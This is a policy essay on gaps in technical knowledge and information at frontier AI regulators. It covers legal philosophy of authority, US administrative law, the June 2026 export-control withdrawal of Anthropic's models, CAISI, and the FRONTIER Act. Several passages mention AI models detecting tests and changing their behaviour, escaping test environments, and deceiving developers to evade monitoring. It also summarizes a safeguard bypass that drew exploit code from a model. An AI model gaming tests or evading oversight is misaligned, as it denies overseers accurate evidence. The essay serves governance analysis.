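# Expertise and information gaps in regulators and review boards for frontier AI

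## Legal authority and technical knowledge

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several US laws and bills define them as models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A handful of companies build them and employ most of the people who understand them in detail.

Governments have started to set up statutory offices to oversee frontier AI. These are public posts or bodies whose powers come from the law that creates them, regardless of how skilled the people who run them are. The European Union has an AI Office, New York has passed a law to create its own office, and a proposal in Washington would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The strongest power such an office can hold is rulemaking, which means setting general rules that bind every company the law covers.

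A legislature can give an official the authority to set rules, but the official may still lack the technical knowledge to choose good ones. For example, a law might authorize an office to decide how developers should test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Being appointed to run that office would not teach the official which tests work.

### The right to decide and the ability to judge

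Philosophers usually mark this difference by distinguishing theoretical from practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) defines a theoretical authority as someone whose judgment gives others a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. A practical authority's directives give others a reason to act. Most theorists add that a legitimate authority's directives are binding whatever their content. For example, a 55 mph speed limit binds drivers because the right body set it in the right way, even if 60 would have been just as safe.

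The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote the most influential account of when practical authority is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, he framed the question as how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. According to his answer, the "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate if the people under it would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The test applies separately to each person and subject, so the same body can have authority over some people on some subjects and lack it elsewhere.

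Under Raz's test, a frontier AI office can have a claim to direct developers that know their own models far better than any official does, as long as it knows enough to avoid ordering something useless or harmful. Raz listed bias among the reasons a person might do better to defer, and he thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. A company racing its competitors may understand the risk of a release very well and still be a poor judge of whether the public should bear it. Several companies may also want a safety rule that none of them would adopt alone.

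Knowing more does not by itself give someone authority over others. The philosopher Stephen Darwall made this point against Raz with the example of a financial adviser. A client might do better by following the adviser's instructions exactly, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives even if the person issuing them has no corresponding right. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) gives a simpler example. A gardener who copies a skilled neighbor's methods is not obeying the neighbor, who has given no instructions.

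Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy". He would answer a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. In Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied the argument to the idea that economists should get extra votes because they know best about the economy. They may know best, but some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and for Estlund that is enough to block the inference. Many democrats instead deny that political questions have true answers, or that a small elite knows them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his position, explains that Estlund finds neither denial conclusive and instead rejects the inference from knowing to ruling.

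An AI office's legal power to set a testing standard does not make the standard sound. Inferring knowledge from authority is as invalid as inferring authority from knowledge, and for AI offices it is the more tempting mistake. An appointment can lead to knowledge because it may bring a budget for staff, access to documents and a stream of substantive criticism, but a law can create the post without them.

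Knowledge still matters to legitimacy. Estlund's model is the jury trial, where a proper verdict binds even when it is wrong, and a jailer may not free a convict just because they privately think the convict is innocent. Verdicts have this authority because trials tend, imperfectly, to get things right. Nobody would owe the same respect to a verdict reached by flipping a coin. By the same reasoning, a mistaken AI rule can still bind the companies it covers, but an office whose procedures have no tendency to find good rules has a much weaker claim to obedience.

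### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Officials can lack the knowledge they need for quite different reasons, and a cure for one kind of ignorance may do nothing for another.

An expertise gap exists when the regulator lacks people able to understand and judge technical evidence. For example, a developer might hand over a complete report on how hard its staff tried to make a model write malware, but nobody at the regulator can tell a serious attempt from a half-hearted one. The regulator then needs different staff rather than more documents. John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work at the company Norm Ai, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* that agencies should hire engineers and AI researchers to work alongside their lawyers. Their argument is not neutral, since they expect such hires to make agencies more comfortable with changes that speed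 up the adoption of AI. Hiring is also hard because AI developers are competing for the same scarce people, as Howell (2024) points out in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* Howell adds that officials need to know how the companies and their industries operate as well as how the technology works.

An information gap exists when a company holds facts that the regulator has not seen. A developer's internal tests might show that a model tried to break out of its test environment, and the developer might tell no one. Officials could not learn of this through expertise alone. They need an information right, meaning a legal power to receive reports, demand documents, test models or enter a company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives an example from outside frontier AI, a program called COMPAS that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its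 workings are a trade secret, but they are simple enough that any reviewer with statistical training could assess them if given access.

Sometimes the uncertainty is shared, and neither side knows the answer because the science does not yet supply it. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, as Rost notes, so a good test result may show only that the model recognized the test. Full access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not resolve this problem. Rost offers his wider conclusions as hypotheses because they rest on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements. It remains unclear how much disclosure can achieve in practice. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, compared official texts from the EU, the US and China with the state of research. It found laws and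 orders that called for safety evaluations in areas where none existed, and real doubt about what the existing evaluations measured.

Howell connects this to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Howell counted 767 uses of "risk" in the EU's AI Act, while "uncertainty" appeared only in the sense of legal uncertainty. The drafters had assumed that developers know what the dangers are. Where developers don't know, recruitment and disclosure are not enough, and the office also has to fund or demand research and write rules it can revise when results come in.

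Hiring and disclosure can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because it depends on that industry for information or staff. Even without corruption, officials who came from the leading labs, expect to go back, and read mostly what those labs write will tend to see problems the way the labs do. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration, disclosure and approval rules could also entrench the largest AI companies by keeping smaller ones out.

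### How much each kind of rule demands

How much these gaps matter depends on what the regulator is trying to do. Registration and reporting rules require the least technical knowledge. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. Officials can set such a threshold and write a list of questions without knowing what makes a model safe. Enforcement requires more. Reuel and colleagues observed in 2024 that there was no way to verify whether someone was training a large model, though researchers had proposed chips that would report or limit their own computations.

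The classic analysis of required risk-management processes, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules govern what the company does, and performance-based rules govern the results. Management-based rules govern planning by requiring the company to identify its hazards, decide how to control them and write the plan down. The paper's best example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to "poke and sniff" carcasses, which can't detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their process where contamination could be controlled, set their own limits for each point, monitor them, and keep records that inspectors could review.

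This approach appeals to an under-informed regulator because the companies, which know the most about the hazards, do the planning. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies have no natural motive to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know. Officials therefore still need a general grasp of the goal and some ability to tell a real plan from one written for show. Massachusetts required companies to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry the plans out. Even so, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with such planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food-safety rules. They favor the same approach for AI.

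A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company, so the regulator must be able to measure the result. This can be easy for a narrow product. Coglianese and Crum think a car's AI-assisted brakes could face the ordinary brake test, for example. But with a general-purpose model, the outputs that matter may be too numerous or too hard to define for any outsider to monitor. To enforce a rule that no model may give "significant help" with a cyberattack, the regulator would need a way to measure help and a defensible threshold for "significant".

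To write technical specifications, officials must know which methods will produce the intended result for every company and for as long as the rule lasts. They can easily get this wrong. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which may not prevent discrimination because a model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. Much of their argument rests on the variety of AI, from film recommendations to self-driving cars. This variety matters less for frontier models, which a few companies build in broadly similar ways. The speed of change is a bigger obstacle for these models, because a specification can be out of date within months.

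Whether performance standards or technology standards require more technical knowledge from a regulator depends on the case. In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, performance standards suit cases where results are easy to measure, and technology standards suit industries where companies are similar and their methods are stable. A well-understood specification, such as a rule that no single employee may copy a model's weights, may require less technical knowledge from a regulator than a limit on biological risk.

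A regulator can order a developer to halt a model without knowing how to fix the problem. Italy's data protection regulator did something close to this when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Justifying such an order on safety grounds takes more knowledge, because the regulator must establish, often quickly, that the particular model's danger outweighs the drawbacks of halting it. How much evidence this takes depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. The regulator's own doubts may be sufficient if the law requires the developer to show that a model is safe, but if the regulator must show danger, a stop order can require more evidence than anything else it does.

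Whether a regulator has enough expertise depends on the rule it has to apply. An office with a dozen good lawyers, two engineers and a right to receive incident reports could start running a register of frontier developers immediately, and could probably check whether a company had followed its own safety plan. It could not defend a numerical limit on dangerous capabilities, though it might be closer to doing so after two years of reading reports.

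### How US law treats agency expertise

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, and explain its final decision in light of them. This "notice and comment" procedure can bring in a good deal of expertise from outside government. It does less to close information gaps, because companies choose what to include in their comments.

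Courts can enforce the duty to give reasons by overturning decisions that an agency has not adequately explained. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which arose when the federal road safety agency withdrew a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The agency doubted that automatic belts would do much good, since drivers could detach them. The Court found that the agency had overlooked the difference between detachable automatic belts and ordinary manual ones, and had never explained why it did not require belts that could not be detached. The withdrawal lacked a "rational connection between facts and judgment", which made it "arbitrary and capricious". An AI office would likewise have to justify either tightening its rules or dropping them. However, the test assesses how an agency reasoned from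 the record, so a rule can pass and still turn out to be wrong.

Until recently, U.S. courts also deferred to agencies on the meaning of the statutes they administer. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even when the judges would have read it differently. Part of the rationale was that agencies know their field, which comes close to treating the power to administer a law as a sign of understanding it. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, courts must now use their independent judgment and may not defer to an agency merely because a law is ambiguous.

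Courts still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices under the more deferential standard of *State Farm*. Congress can also authorize an agency to define a term, and judges then check only whether the agency stayed within that authority. If, in an AI statute, Congress tells an agency to define "catastrophic risk" by rule, the agency's engineers will have a large say in what it means. But if Congress leaves the phrase vague and doesn't say who should define it, the final decision belongs to a judge, who will usually know less about AI than the agency does.

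## The United States' June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department forced Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release. Congress had not given any agency the job of approving frontier models, so the department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The government had a small office of specialists who tested such models, but it had no legal power over the decision and, according to press reports, little influence on it.

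### The order, the withdrawal and the return

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

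The framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The departments running the framework must consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the government's AI testers, but NIST does not help run it.

Trump issued the order under the president's general constitutional and legal authority, and it directs federal agencies rather than companies. Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce could still use its export controls.

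Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Late in the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

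Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a license for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported that Lutnick gave this risk as the reason (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

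Commerce had never applied these powers to an AI model in this way. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, but the license requirement applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

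Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, the department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

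The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a legal order. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes this detail to a single unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed that it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. After further government testing, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9.

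### What CAISI had to work with

The government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which checks for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its main work stayed about the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

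CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026, it announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, so all the major U.S. developers were taking part. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Experts from other agencies can join the testing, some of which can take place in classified settings.

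The center does this on a small budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article that argues for strengthening the center, puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The British equivalent has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Still, CAISI's team has a strong reputation in Washington, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

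On paper, CAISI had people who could judge technical evidence and a way to see what the companies knew. But the companies had granted access voluntarily, and no one in industry or government was legally required to act on the center's findings. The public could not easily judge its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

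### What officials knew on June 12

The government had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work with U.S. officials and other testers to find holes in the safeguards. An unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Transformer writes more cautiously that CAISI "seems to have tested" the model days before it went offline, and that the center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. None of these accounts shows what Fall or his staff told the officials who made the decision.

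Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. The article gives no source for this description, but it cites a Politico list of the officials involved in the early discussions that includes nobody from CAISI.

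Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, answered questions about the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI, another part of the department, handled assessments. His answer is compatible with CAISI having supported the letter, but he is not reported to have said that it did.

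The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter.

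If Anthropic is right, a quick comparison with older models, which CAISI was well placed to run, would have shown Lutnick that the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. The department may have had other reasons, though, such as intelligence about foreign users that it could not share. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The usual information gap was partly reversed, since the company did not know what the regulator knew.

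In June, Lutnick and CAISI also had no shared standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so finding one is not enough to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

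CAISI seems to have played a larger part in getting the models back. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind the talks on restoring access. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and updated safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

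### Changes at the top of CAISI

Fall had been in the job for only about two months. The first choice for director that spring was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House forced him out in April after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

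Putting a developer's former employee in charge of the office that tests its models creates a risk of regulatory capture. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the post, and the government could have reduced the conflict further by having someone else oversee the tests of Anthropic's models. Instead, CAISI lost a director with direct experience of frontier research. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had a long record in government research, but his background was not in building frontier models.

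In May, Commerce removed a section of its website about CAISI's new testing agreements. Transformer reports, without naming a source, that in June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says CAISI has published assessments of some Chinese models but gives no dates, so the extent of the halt is unclear.

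Fall resigned in July, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. That month, the White House started the Gold Eagle program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The named participants included Commerce but not CAISI.

### Speed, secrecy and licensing

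The government had some good reasons to act quickly and in private. Notice-and-comment rulemaking takes months, and a foreign intelligence service with access to a strong hacking model could do a lot of damage in that time. Publishing the details of a bypass would help others copy it, and developers could train their models to look safe on a test if they knew its contents. Private letters are also an established practice in export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends them about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

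These are reasons to keep a particular exploit secret for a while, and perhaps the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the standard a model has to meet. Other developers need to know what kind of weakness would lead the government to block a product. Just Security urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat and on what companies must do about it.

Acting by letter also removed an opportunity for experts in other departments to object. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, but Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not require their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Another proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would limit emergency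 orders against AI developers.

Critics, including Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), argue that the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models in all but name. The White House rejects this description. After an unnamed source said that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

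The official was right about the law as it applied to OpenAI. But S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House committee companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for holding back models whose developers ignore the voluntary route. A developer that has seen a competitor withdraw its two best models overnight has a strong reason to ask first. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, although a source told Axios in June that OpenAI's talks with the administration had started earlier. In practice this is close to licensing, but without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally contain. An unnamed source explained the request to OpenAI by saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which gives other companies very little guidance.

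The framework in the June executive order could have clarified some of this. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the document, but it did not release the text, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still published nothing by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether the tests measure anything useful, or whether the framework deals with problems the Congressional Research Service raised in July, such as developers declining to take part or a review period too short to find the risks.

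### What H.R. 9363 would change

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can shrink or sideline it without asking Congress. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, still inside NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee considered in late June, would authorize $20 million a year. Commerce could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The whole provision would expire after five years.

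This would modestly increase resources. Some lawmakers wanted more, according to two unnamed sources cited by Transformer, but a House spending rule capped the amount. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million. H.R. 9363 would require the director to have suitable experience, but it would let Commerce decide what counts. It also wouldn't protect the director from dismissal, so an administration could again remove one after four days.

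The center's findings would not be binding. Testing would remain voluntary, and the bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It would also bar every level of government from using information that a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. This should make developers more willing to share information, but officials who learn of a serious danger through the center might need to find another source before they could act on it. The bill does not make clear whether the ban would cover the results of the center's own tests of a company's model.

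The bill would do more to ensure that officials hear from the center. The director would have a guaranteed place in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The guaranteed place might not have helped much in June 2026, since Kessler says there was no interagency review to attend. Fall could have sent the council CAISI's view of the Amazon report without waiting for an invitation, though Lutnick could still have sent the letter. The director could also publish the center's evaluations, minus confidential company information, so officials would find it harder to ignore a finding without explaining why.

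## The proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which two House members introduced on July 23, 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could set binding rules for frontier developers. The team of testers that H.R. 9363 would give legal standing to has no power over companies. But the FRONTIER Act contains almost nothing on what the Under Secretary should know, who would work for them or where the money would come from.

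The sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan is now rewriting the bill, but the only complete text so far is the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. "Large" developers, which over three years have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million, must also publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework, and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that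 the government licenses to assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack with no real human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

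### An office created in the definitions

Item 21 in the bill's list of definitions names the post in one line and lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint its holder. Later sections assign the Under Secretary many duties, but none of them sets up an office, authorizes a budget, allows special hiring or protects the Under Secretary from dismissal.

The president nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The Constitution allows Congress to let the head of a department appoint lesser officers, but an under secretary appointed this way would not have to answer senators' questions about AI before taking the job.

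The Secretary could still appoint a leading safety researcher, but the lack of funding would be harder to overcome. The FRONTIER Act gives the office only one source of income, a registration fee on large developers, and ties that fee to the cost of running the register. Congress could pay for the rest through its annual spending bills, but the Act does not require it to.

The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given the regulator more resources. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that it would have formally established CAISI and authorized $100 million a year for it. The funding would have lasted three fiscal years, and the center could also have paid technical experts above the normal civil service scale and charged a wider range of fees. Its director, also appointed by the Secretary, would have held most of the duties that the July bill gives the Under Secretary.

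Procedure may explain some of the change. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors broke it up. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while the Science Committee took up H.R. 9363.

If Congress passed both bills, the testers would work at CAISI, while another office in the Commerce Department would have the power to write rules. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, which had already lost influence by July. The Under Secretary could ask the center for help, but H.R. 9363's limits on the use of company information might prevent the office that writes the rules from using some of what CAISI's testers know.

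### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a period that would begin before anyone held the post. Every rule would have to go through notice and comment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the bill does limit it to a list of subjects, but those subjects are difficult.

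One set of rules would fix minimum requirements for frameworks. A framework has to explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights from theft. An under-informed office could repeat these headings as a rule and let companies fill them in as they liked. To set a real minimum, officials would need to judge, for example, how much help with a pathogen should count as dangerous, or what it takes to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights. The bill directs developers to draw on widely accepted practices, but this helps only where the field has agreed on some.

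Another set would define which changes to a model are "substantial", requiring the developer to publish a new report, and which changes to a framework are "material", requiring the developer to justify them in public. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, but officials would have to work out which changes qualify. Developers update their models constantly, and the same new tool may add little to one model and a great deal to another. If the threshold is too low, the office will receive more reports on trivial updates than it can handle, but if it is too high, a developer could add a dangerous ability without telling anyone.

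The remaining set covers the licensing and oversight of IVOs and depends on the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches an acceptable level if its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody has a method that can reliably tell these two situations apart, so this is a case of shared uncertainty. The benefits are hard to estimate too. The bill gives no guidance on how to add up new medicines, profits and lost jobs, or on whether it matters that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who gain.

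The test also compares total benefits with total risks, so a very useful model could pass even if its developer ignored a cheap safeguard. An Under Secretary with good analysts might notice this and correct for it in the minimum requirements for IVO assessments.

If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, large developers would still need a framework a year after enactment, even without the minimum requirements. But very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on the work. An office with no staff could therefore delay independent verification indefinitely.

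### Who has to be qualified

The drafters were much more careful about the competence of private reviewers. The firm that audits a large developer each year must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. An applicant for an IVO license must disclose the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The partner in charge must sign each report and certify that the IVO was qualified to write it.

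The Under Secretary, who judges these qualifications, faces no comparable condition. The bill sets no rule about an Under Secretary's previous work on AI or for the companies it covers, although general federal ethics law would keep them out of matters in which they had a financial stake.

Expert panels could make up for some of this. The licensing rules must include procedures for forming panels on particular catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking IVO licenses. The panels would have no formal role in setting the minimum requirements for frameworks or in defining a substantial modification, where outside advice would be just as useful. The bill lets the Under Secretary write the rules for who sits on the panels, and the Under Secretary could ignore their recommendations.

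### What the office would learn

The bill addresses the information gap more than the expertise gap. CAISI sees what companies agree to show it, but the Under Secretary would have a legal right to receive documents regularly.

| Document | Who must provide it | When | What reaches the Under Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Within a year, with a review every year | The full text, even if the public version has redactions |
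| Report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Before or at release | The full text |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The report |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | The summary |
| Compliance audit | Large developers | Every year | A redacted copy, although another clause seems to require the full text |
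| IVO assessment | The IVO of each very large developer | At least every six months | The full report, with supporting material on request |

Reportable incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The duty to report on internal use also matters, because a company may use a powerful model for its own research for months before the public hears of it.

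The office could not test a model itself, enter a developer's premises, or demand whatever documents it wanted. As the nearest substitute, it could order an extra IVO assessment, for example after a serious incident. It could not fine anyone either. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Employees could use the incident channel too, since it accepts reports from the public. The Great American AI Act draft would have protected whistleblowers throughout the industry, but the sponsors left those protections out of the July bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd because an employee could tell the Under Secretary about a danger and then lose their job for it.

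The Under Secretary must review every incident and risk report that developers file. Without technical staff, the office could meet this duty and learn very little from the reports.

### Independent verification organizations

IVOs come from regulatory markets, an idea proposed in 2019 by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their model, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must hire one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways to reach those outcomes, and the government revokes the license of any that fall short. The attraction for a government is that private firms can pay for technical talent and change their methods faster than an agency can.

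Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a license to assess developers would first submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must set out the benchmarks and methods the applicant will use, how it will deal with any failings it finds, and how it will keep its methods up to date. To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

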